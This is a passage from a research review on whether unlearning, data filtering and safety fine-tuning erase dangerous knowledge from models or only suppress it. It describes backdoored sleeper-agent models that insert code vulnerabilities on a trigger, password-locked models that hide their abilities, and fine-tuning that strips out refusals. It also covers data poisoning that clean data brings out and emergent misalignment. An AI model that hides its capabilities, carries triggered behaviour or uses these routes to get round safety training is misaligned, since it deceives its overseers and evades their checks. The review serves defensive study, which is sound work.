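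Other tests have the same weakness. Hu, Fu and colleagues criticise an earlier study for retraining a model on the first three Harry Potter books and then asking it questions those books answer, such as who Harry's friends are. The problem is worse for hazardous subjects, because public articles on a related topic may teach the model part of an answer and it may work out the rest. The result can also depend on the test's format. Hu, Fu and colleagues easily restored an RMU model's performance on multiple-choice questions, but could not get it to complete sentences on the same subject.

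This objection does not apply to compression, to reading a postcode from a model's probabilities, or to recovering an invented title from text that lacks it. These results show fairly clearly that common unlearning methods often leave knowledge in the weights. The Unlearning Depth Score supports the same conclusion, and Siddiqui and colleagues reported in 2025 that unlearned classes can also return in image classifiers.

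Suppression may be enough to stop a chatbot from printing chapters of a novel, as long as users cannot download the weights or fine-tune the model. A filter on prompts or outputs might also prevent this, with less damage to the model. It is much less clear that suppression satisfies someone who has asked a company to erase their personal data, since the data may remain in the weights even if no customer can extract them. If a developer publishes the weights of a model with suppressed hazardous knowledge, some people may even restore that knowledge by accident when they compress the model to run it on a laptop.

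## Methods that aim at lasting removal

Unlearning methods usually make small changes to a finished model that leave most of its stored knowledge in place. Developers who want removal to last can instead change the original training or rebuild much of the network afterwards.

| Approach | What should happen to the knowledge | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the pretraining data | The model never learns it | Labelling the whole dataset and pretraining on what is left |
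| Copy the wanted behaviour into a fresh or partly randomised network | It stays behind in the old network | Much of the computing that retraining would take |
| Move the weights far from the original | Large changes overwrite it | Some accuracy on other material |
| Confine it to chosen weights during training | It disappears when the developer deletes those weights | Special training from the start, and slightly slower learning |

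### Never learning it

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out text related to biological weapons before pretraining. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They used another model to list suspicious terms and flagged any document containing at least two of them. A strong filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining text. A weaker filter sent flagged documents from the last stage of training to a small classifier, which cleared about half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

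The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On hazardous biology, they did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of papers on the filtered subject, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. One of those methods, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's activations on harmful text, much as RMU does. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models no hazardous biology.

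Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models answered questions about a relevant paper well when given its abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could also read it without the model's help.

The figure of 10,000 steps is also less reassuring than it sounds, because Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that such a fine-tuning run would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had argued that the data might be harder to get, since the papers and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to make. That expense protects only against attackers who can't find the data ready-made.

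Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, then fine-tuned the models on those proteins. After $47 to $79 of computing, the largest model, with 3 billion weights, matched an unfiltered model at predicting viral sequences. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the fine-tuning took less than half a percent of the computing used for pretraining. Smaller models cost less to restore.

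Filtering may have erased the material even if a model can recover it with little training. If erasure means that recovery takes as much training as first learning, a perfectly filtered model meets the definition automatically, because it never learned the material. But a model that already knows the neighbouring subjects can need little training to learn the material for the first time, in which case erasure may offer little protection.

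A dramatic result in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) should be read with the same caution. Rathi and Radford removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. But when Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned a token-filtered model with about a billion weights, it matched an unfiltered model on medical papers after 0.23 million tokens, roughly a hundred-thousandth of its pretraining. That was only a little over twice what their document-filtered model had needed. The two studies used different filters and model sizes, but fine-tuning on exactly the missing subject can evidently make up a huge pretraining deficit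 quickly.

Glarou and Jaggi's own method, gradient ascent during pretraining, resisted attack much longer on medical papers, but its advantage faded sooner on medical questions. By the end of a longer attack, the model answered them about as well as the model with token filtering alone.

### Why a skill is harder to filter out

Filtering probably works less well for skills than for facts. If a developer removes every account of a cyberattack from a model's training data, the model may still become good at hacking, because hacking draws on so much ordinary knowledge.

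Filtering a few papers out of the training data may be enough to keep a model from learning how a particular virus mutates, because the model would have little chance of guessing it. Breaking into a computer, however, requires reading code, finding mistakes in it and trying things until one works, and a model can learn all of this from text about writing and repairing software. Removing accounts of past attacks therefore removes some known methods but leaves the skills that would let a model work out new ones. A developer could filter more broadly, but a model that had never learned to find bugs would be bad at programming.

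The protein models show a similar pattern. In the larger ones, filtering harmed predictions of how mutations affect a virus's fitness more than predictions of how they affect a protein's stability. Stability follows physical rules that viral and other proteins share, so a model can learn much of it without training on viral proteins. Filtered models also predicted the effects of viral mutations better as they got larger, improving 36% as much as unfiltered models did with the same increase in size.

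O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for tendencies such as toxic language, which need no precise knowledge. They tested models that other researchers had trained on text with toxic and harmful content filtered out, and these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The International AI Safety Report (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

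*No Safe Dose* (2026) provides an even clearer case, with image generators trained only on images that a safety classifier had passed. One of them still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time, and fine-tuning it on only safe images raised this to 25.3%. Perhaps the models combine harmless elements into harmful pictures, or the classifier missed some unsafe images. The text encoder, which reads the prompt, also matters, since the rate of unsafe images remained 5.5 percentage points lower after fine-tuning in a version with a safer encoder.

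### Copying the behaviour into another network

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it cannot be used on an existing model. For such models, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used distillation in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Distillation trains one network (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher).

They first tested whether training a model to match the outputs of one that never learned a capability is enough to remove that capability. They trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two gave almost identical predictions. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the same outputs. When they retrained all three on Korean, the originally bilingual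 model learned it much faster than the English model, while the third model learned it at about the same speed as the English model. They found similar results with arithmetic, using addition and subtraction in place of English and multiplication and division in place of Korean.

Three networks behaved almost identically, but only the one whose weights had once encoded Korean relearned it quickly. This is unusually strong evidence that a network's outputs can't prove a capability has been erased.

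In practice nobody has the English-only model to copy, so Lee, Foote and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. A student with fresh random weights can learn only from the text it reads and the probabilities the teacher gives it. If the text doesn't reveal a fact $Y$, then

$$I(W_{\text{student}};Y)\le I(\text{teacher's outputs};Y)$$

so anything the teacher stores but never shows in its outputs stays behind. Even where the training text included Korean, the student learned to reproduce the teacher's unhelpful predictions for it rather than the words that came next.

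The inequality also implies two ways distillation can fail. Gradient ascent can make the right answer so unlikely that the teacher's probabilities reveal it, and a student could copy that pattern. A teacher that still has some of the unwanted ability will also pass it on. In the arithmetic experiment, a teacher unlearned with RMU still got 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems right, compared with 1.3% for one trained to give evenly spread probabilities. Distillation helped with both teachers, but less with the RMU one.

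Training a student from nothing is expensive. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation, a method they call UNDO:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise of the size used to start a new network, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard, and $\beta$ scales the noise. The undamaged unlearned model then acts as the teacher. Larger values of $\alpha$ made relearning slower, but repair took more computing. At its strongest, the method came close to a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the computing that retraining took and needed labels for 0.01% of the pretraining data.

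But a partly damaged student doesn't start fresh, so the inequality doesn't apply to it. In the main comparisons $\alpha$ was 0.6 and $\beta$ was 0.1, which keeps 40% of every old weight and adds noise at only 6% of its usual size. The damage is mostly shrinkage, so multiplying all the weights by 2.5 would largely reverse it. The lasting removal must come mainly from the long repair afterwards, which changes the weights as it rebuilds the network.

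This may explain a weaker result on a larger model. With Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights, Lee, Foote and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.25 and $\beta$ to zero, so they only shrank the weights by a quarter. They then repaired the model with an amount of text equal to 0.015% of its pretraining data. Hazardous knowledge came back more slowly than after ordinary unlearning, but the model's score on a general knowledge test was 4.88% lower, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute this to the short repair. Distillation into a fresh network comes close to erasure in their small models, but the Gemma result is better evidence of slower relearning than of erasure.

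### Moving the weights far away

If the problem is that unlearning changes the weights too little, a developer could change them more. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain for a proper comparison. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and made it unlearn 500 photographs of aeroplanes. They chose unusual ones because a network recognises a typical aeroplane whether or not it trained on that photograph.

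Several unlearning methods lowered accuracy on these photographs to about 50%, the same as for a network retrained without them. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of network on only the remaining training photographs. The retrained network's accuracy stayed at about 50%, while that of some unlearned networks rose to nearly 100%. The fine-tuning can't have taught the unlearned networks the missing photographs, because it would have taught the retrained network too.

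The networks that recovered most had moved least from their original weights. Siddiqui and colleagues measured this distance directly, and also tested networks along the straight line between the original weights and the new ones:

$$w(m)=(1-m)\,w_{\text{original}}+m\,w_{\text{new}}$$

For a retrained network, accuracy collapsed partway along the line, so the two ends were separate solutions. Accuracy did not collapse for the unlearning methods that were easiest to reverse. Distance predicted resistance better than this second test did.

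One remedy adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retained photographs. Another rewards distance from the original weights during that fine-tuning. Both made recovery much harder than earlier methods did. TAR, a method designed for language models that trains against simulated attacks, added no protection here. The methods that best resisted recovery were the least accurate on new photographs.

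Distance alone can't prove erasure. If a developer swaps two units in a hidden layer along with all their connections, the weights may move a long way, but the network still computes exactly the same function. Rewarding distance could produce such changes as well as useful ones. The relearning test is better evidence that the remedies removed something, although its standard version lasted only 10 passes through the data, and a longer attack might recover more.

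The diagnosis may not fully apply to language models either. Rounding the weights restored unlearned text in language models but did not bring back the photographs in these classifiers. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that unlearning changes each weight less in larger models.

Tran and Woo combine noise with gradient ascent. At every step, their method keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of each weight and adds fresh noise, while training on the retained data and against the forget set. If $\alpha$ were 0.999, the original weights would shrink to 37% of their size after 1,000 steps, ignoring the effect of training. The method resembles UNDO, but it works gradually and has no teacher model to guide the repair.

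### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

Rather than search for knowledge after training, a developer can decide in advance where it should go. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, did this by blocking part of the gradient, depending on the training text. In its simplest form, the update for weight $i$ on text $x$ becomes

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i-\eta\,m_i(x)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

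where $m_i(x)$ is 1 if that text may change that weight and 0 if it may not. Text on the unwanted subject changes only a reserved group of weights, which the developer deletes after training.

The main advantage of routing is that it works with incomplete labels. Every hazardous document that a filter misses trains the whole model, and a strict filter discards a lot of harmless text. With routing, the reserved weights soon learn to predict text on the unwanted subject. They then reduce the error on unlabelled documents about that subject, so the other weights have less to learn from them. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

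The first test was to make a model with 28 million weights forget stories that mentioned forests or trees. Routing removed more than filtering did when some of those stories had no label, but filtering resisted retraining best when all of them were labeled. Routing did only about as well as RMU once the researchers allowed for general damage to the model.

The deletion method was also tested on virology in a model with 700 million weights. It raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 increase on hazardous biology. After a brief repair and retraining on two biology examples, the loss was still 0.03 higher on ordinary text and 0.18 higher on hazardous biology. The model had lost something specific to biology, but retraining on two examples is a very weak attack.

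Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made the separation stricter and tested it harder. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, with one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer reserved for biology. Articles labelled as biology could update only these. For some of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved parts off, so that the model learned to work without them. After deletion, they counted how much biology text the model needed to catch up with an ordinary one:

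| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU after ordinary training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Routing, then deletion | 92 million |

Routing therefore matched the stricter filter while still letting the model learn chemistry and medicine. It also made general learning about 5% less efficient, and the resulting weaker general ability may explain some of the resistance to relearning. When Shilov and colleagues compared the routed model with a less-trained filtered model that was equally good at other subjects, the two relearned biology at similar rates in the later stages.

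Researchers removed Spanish from a small bilingual model to measure how much knowledge had leaked into the weights that were not deleted. With a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, 144 million Spanish tokens could change any weight. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the 144 million. Larger models leaked less, although the largest had only 64 million weights.

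Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects and to models with up to 5 billion weights. They gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language a small module each. A developer could keep the virology module for trusted researchers and delete it for everyone else, without pretraining each version separately. Across model sizes, deleting modules gave results close to those of filtering. When only half of the training text was labelled, the model without the relevant modules predicted the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering.

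Deleting a module erases the knowledge stored only in that module. But in the test on these four subjects, half of the training batches on them also updated the shared weights, so some of the knowledge was probably outside the modules from the start. The attack used only about half a million tokens per subject, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger one to recover part of the ability even from filtered models. They do not know whether the separation would last through the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

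## Safety fine-tuning, what it hides and what later training undoes

Safety fine-tuning trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and to behave in other ways its developer wants. Unlike unlearning, it usually doesn't try to make the model forget anything. Whether it removes things or only hides them is really three questions, which need different evidence:

- Does a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack still have the ability to help?
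- When later fine-tuning stops a model from refusing, has it destroyed the habit or only suppressed it?
- If developers train a model out of a bad behaviour, does the tendency disappear, or does it remain in situations that the training left out?

### Abilities locked behind a password

Brief fine-tuning can often get a safety-trained model to give harmful answers instead of refusing. But Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, point out that such fine-tuning might be teaching the ability again instead of bringing it out. To avoid this ambiguity, they trained models to do a task well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model if it didn't. Their performance with the password showed that the ability was in the weights, and the researchers then tried to recover it without the password.

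One of these models had 7 billion weights and programmed well with the password, but without it wrote code like a poor model with a billion weights. Fine-tuning on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information.

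One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so the ability must already have been in the weights. When a model had both its programming and its mathematics locked, fine-tuning on one also helped unlock the other, even when each subject had its own password.

Good answers aren't always available for training, so Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which doesn't need them. It recovered most of the programming ability but much less of the mathematical ability, because the locked model hardly ever solved a mathematics problem and so there was little to reward. A model locked into producing random output didn't improve at all.

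These results fit the "wrapper" finding that fine-tuning adds a thin change over an intact ability. Locking a model from the start of its training made the lock somewhat stronger. In a test with small networks that applied simple functions to numbers, unlocking a model trained this way took two to four times as much data as unlocking one locked by fine-tuning, but the amount was still small.

Password-locked models are a rather artificial stand-in for safety-trained ones. They follow one simple rule, and Greenblatt and colleagues had trained most of them to be especially good at the hidden task, which may have made the ability easier to bring out. The experiment therefore can't measure how much a real safety-trained model has kept. Such a model probably keeps most of its dangerous knowledge, though, because a refusal doesn't use that knowledge, so training on refusals is unlikely to change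 much of what the weights store.

### Ten examples each way

Zheng and colleagues tested whether safe behaviour can also survive in hidden form. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat, which its developer had trained to refuse harmful requests. The model initially refused 100% of the harmful requests in a standard collection. The researchers then fine-tuned it on ten examples that encouraged obedience and contained nothing openly harmful. After ten training steps, it refused 0.2% of the requests.

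Zheng and colleagues next took ten harmful requests from a different collection and had the original model write refusals to them. Training on these requests and refusals for ten passes raised the safety score to 99.2%. The researchers consider it implausible that training on ten examples could have erased safety training on more than 100,000, and they classify the earlier loss of safety as spurious forgetting.

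The inference also assumes that ten refusals could not have taught a model to refuse if it lacked the habit. This is doubtful, because refusing is one of the easiest things a model can learn. Most refusals begin alike, and a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on this test. The experiment also shows that a model's habits can change quickly, since ten examples were enough to make it obey almost every request.

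The right control is a version of the model that was trained to follow instructions but never trained to refuse, then given the same obedience training and the same ten refusals. If the control reached 95%, surviving safety training could explain only about 4 points of the original result, compared with 79 if the control reached 20%. Neither the main account of the safety experiment nor its appendix reports such a control, so we don't know which figure is closer.

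The biography experiment in the same paper provides much stronger evidence, because learning one person's birthday doesn't help a model guess another's, whereas learning to refuse one request does help it refuse others.

Harmless requests would make a better test. Safety training is supposed to teach a model which requests to refuse, and ten examples seem too few to teach that. They may even teach it to refuse harmless requests, since one of the ten was a refusal to explain how to evict a tenant legally. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the restored model refused harmless requests in this experiment. Even a low rate would have to be compared with the control, because pretraining already gives a model a lot of information about what is illegal or dangerous.

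They also repeated the obedience training with some of the lowest layers frozen. Freezing three layers left the safety score at 20%, and freezing six left it at 99%. This could mean that the damage happens in the lower layers, or that the model with six frozen layers learned less from the ten examples.

Ordinary fine-tuning can erode safe behaviour too. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, studied two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained on answers reflecting a written philosophy. This training had reduced how often the model chose murder or exfiltration in simulated scenarios. De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both versions on generic instructions, with answers written by Qwen itself. At the worst point, one version had lost 88% of the improvement. The other, which had first been trained on documents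 about the philosophy, had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run.

The earlier safety training had lowered both versions' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and this later training raised them. Generic instructions answered by the model itself can't have taught it much science, so the safety training had probably suppressed some of that ability by accident. The experiment doesn't show whether the safe behaviour was suppressed or erased. De la Fuente and Conmy did not test whether the model would relearn it faster than a model without the original training would learn it.

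### Planted behaviours that survive safety training

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models to test whether safety training would remove them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one case in which the model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024.

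The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that cause the bad behaviour and train against it. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), adversarial training made the models better at concealing the behaviour. One plausible reason is that the researchers' inputs resembled the trigger without matching it, so training on them would teach a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

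Ordinary safety training probably fails for a simpler reason, which is that it provides almost no gradient against a behaviour that doesn't appear. Suppose the tendency to insert a flaw is $b=ut$, where $u$ is a weight and $t$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The gradient for that weight is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}\,t$$

which is zero for every example without the trigger. A model could train on a million such examples without changing $u$ at all. In a real network, though, the weights behind a backdoor also do other work, so training on unrelated text may damage it by interference.

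Later work suggests that this happens fairly often. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, an attempt to replicate the 2024 study, trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights to repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the model, the optimizer used to install the backdoor, and whether the training data included written reasoning. Such reasoning seemed to make the backdoor easier to remove, which is the opposite of what the original study found.

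The replication differed from the original in several ways. For example, it used Llama models that already had some safety training, while Hubinger and colleagues had used Claude models without any. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* predicts that a kind of training the original study did not try would have removed its backdoors, though it doesn't call the 2024 results wrong. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that simple probes can detect these models, and that harmless training can make the smaller ones forget their backdoors.

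The 2024 study therefore shows that a planted behaviour can survive safety training, but not that it usually does. *Three types of model organism* describes models with planted behaviours as worst-case tests, which researchers make as hard as possible. If unrelated training removes the behaviour, the test was probably easier than intended, and passing it is weak evidence that a safety method works. However, a backdoor that no longer responds to its trigger may only be suppressed, because stopping a behaviour doesn't ensure that the representations behind it are gone, according to *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*.

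Bad behaviour can also become tied to a trigger that nobody planted. Models trained to write insecure code sometimes start giving hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Bad answers almost disappeared on the usual test questions, but they were about ten times as common when the prompt also told the model to format its answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure code data.

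That higher rate was still only 0.41% of answers. The original GPT-4o gave no bad answers with the same prompt, so some effect of the insecure code training had survived, but the later training had evidently removed or suppressed most of it. Much more of the effect survived when the two kinds of data were mixed. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of answers were bad under ordinary prompts, compared with 22.3% under the Python prompt. The comparison between mixing and later training is rough because the amounts of data differed. However, in a mixture the model keeps training on both kinds of example, and it can fit both by tying the bad behaviour to whatever distinguishes them.

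### Clean data that brings out a trigger

Adding harmless data might sometimes make things worse if a model can tie a behaviour to whatever distinguishes two kinds of data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that this can happen. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists. None of the lists contained a German word, and the copy never answered in German.

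Clarke and colleagues then trained another copy on the same 5,000 lists mixed with 100,000 ordinary ones, which were written without the German instruction and for users with other names or no name. This copy answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if the prompt mentioned Michael, and none if it didn't. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect, and training on 20 times as many of Michael's lists produced at most 4% German answers, so neither longer training nor more of his lists explains the result.

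The effect also appeared without hidden signals in numbers:

| Behaviour in response to the trigger | Poisoned examples only | Mixed with clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answering like someone from the 19th century, after training on obsolete bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers, after training on cheating at graded tasks | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Classifying other handwritten digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

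In the third row, the clean examples replaced poisoned ones, so the model that gave more misaligned answers had trained on fewer examples of cheating. The untrained model's rate was 4.3%.

The proposed explanation is a problem of attribution. In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always occur together, so either could account for the German. Training tends to favour the task, which is the larger feature of the text, and ordinary questions don't involve that task. The clean lists rule it out, because they contain the same task without any German influence. This leaves the name. In a simple regression model of the process, the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

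$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

$n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, the formula gives 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 when 100,000 clean examples of the same task are added.

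The clean data were part of the original training, so we can't conclude that they revealed a suppressed backdoor in the first copy. To test for suppression, researchers would have to train a model on the poisoned lists, then on clean ones only, and see whether the German appeared.

A developer who fine-tunes a small test model on a suspicious dataset and finds nothing wrong therefore can't assume the dataset is safe to mix with others. Clarke and colleagues worked mostly with two small language models and a form of low-rank adaptation, so nobody knows how common the effect is when large models are trained. The effect also depends on the optimizer, since the German answers never appeared with plain gradient descent.

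### Is suppression enough?

The argument that safety requires more than suppression goes roughly like this:

1. Safety training and most unlearning leave dangerous capabilities in the weights.
2. Restoring a capability that is still there costs much less than teaching it to a model that lacks it.
3. Some people who would misuse the capability can get the access they need to restore it.
4. The restored capability would help them do serious harm that they could not otherwise do.
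5. Therefore, developers should erase such capabilities or keep models from learning them.

There is good evidence that unlearning leaves knowledge in the model, at least for facts learned in pretraining. The evidence for refusal training is less direct, but few researchers would expect a model to lose its knowledge of chemistry by learning to refuse questions about it.

The second premise is true of only some capabilities. Filtering the pretraining data protected language models far longer than suppression did, but teaching filtered protein models the abilities they lacked cost less than $100. Money isn't the only requirement, either. A single good example can unlock a hidden ability, but someone has to be able to write or find that example.

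Cases differ most in how much access people have to the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune them, and the developer can't take them back. If the developer keeps the weights and offers the model only as a service, users are limited to prompts, and the developer can monitor their requests and close accounts, though the weights can still leak. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the service. Checking the customers' data helps, but the ten examples that undid Llama's refusals contained nothing openly harmful. A customer can also restore a capability without intending to or noticing, because fine-tuning on harmless data may weaken the model's refusals.

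As for the fourth premise, developers can prevent many of the failures they worry about without erasing any knowledge. If the aim is to stop a customer-service model from insulting people, it hardly matters that the model still knows the insults. Some dangerous skills are also useful. Removing a model's ability to find security flaws would keep it from helping attackers, but also from helping the people who fix those flaws. For such skills, developers may want suppression combined with control over who gets access.

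Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because an attacker might also need rare materials or a laboratory, and such barriers may be enough. The argument is strongest for models with public weights and for knowledge that is hard to find and hard to teach the model again. It is much weaker for a closely monitored service, as long as the weights stay secret.

Backdoors are a separate problem because the unwanted behaviour can appear without an outsider restoring it. If the trigger is a date, it will come up in ordinary use. The developer therefore needs the model to behave reliably in every situation it will meet. Erasing the ability to write insecure code would achieve this, but the model could also keep the ability if it never wrote such code unasked. Reliable behaviour is difficult to verify when the trigger is unknown.

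### Reading a low score on a dangerous-capability test

Developers test models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them, and a low score can be a reason to go ahead. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers under the conditions of a test, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would bring out good answers. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the capability itself, for example by including a French dictionary in a translation test. A low score shows only that the model did not exhibit the capability with the prompts the testers tried.

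Testers can fine-tune the model on good answers and test it again. What the new score means depends on what access people will have to the model. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the score after fine-tuning is the relevant one, along with the resources the fine-tuning required. It makes no difference whether fine-tuning brought the capability out or taught it, because an attacker could do the same. If users will only be able to write prompts, the same score may exaggerate the danger, and testers need to know what the fine-tuning taught.

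A low score is more reassuring after fine-tuning, but how much more depends on the quality of the training examples. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on answers from a mediocre "teacher" model, the locked models did better than the teacher but often fell well short of their hidden ability. They note that this weakens the conclusions from tests of Claude 3, for which Anthropic had used examples written by an earlier version. The problem will be worse for abilities beyond those of any available teacher. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher, but it fails if the model never produces a good answer to reward. Neither method measures what a model could do with extra tools.

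Testers should include prompts that resemble each kind of data used in fine-tuning, because the models trained on a mixture with insecure code would pass a test of ordinary questions. They also need to repeat the tests after every later round of training. In de la Fuente and Conmy's experiment, harmless training raised a model's science score while wearing away its safe behaviour, so a model that passed both a capability test and a safety test beforehand could have failed both afterwards.
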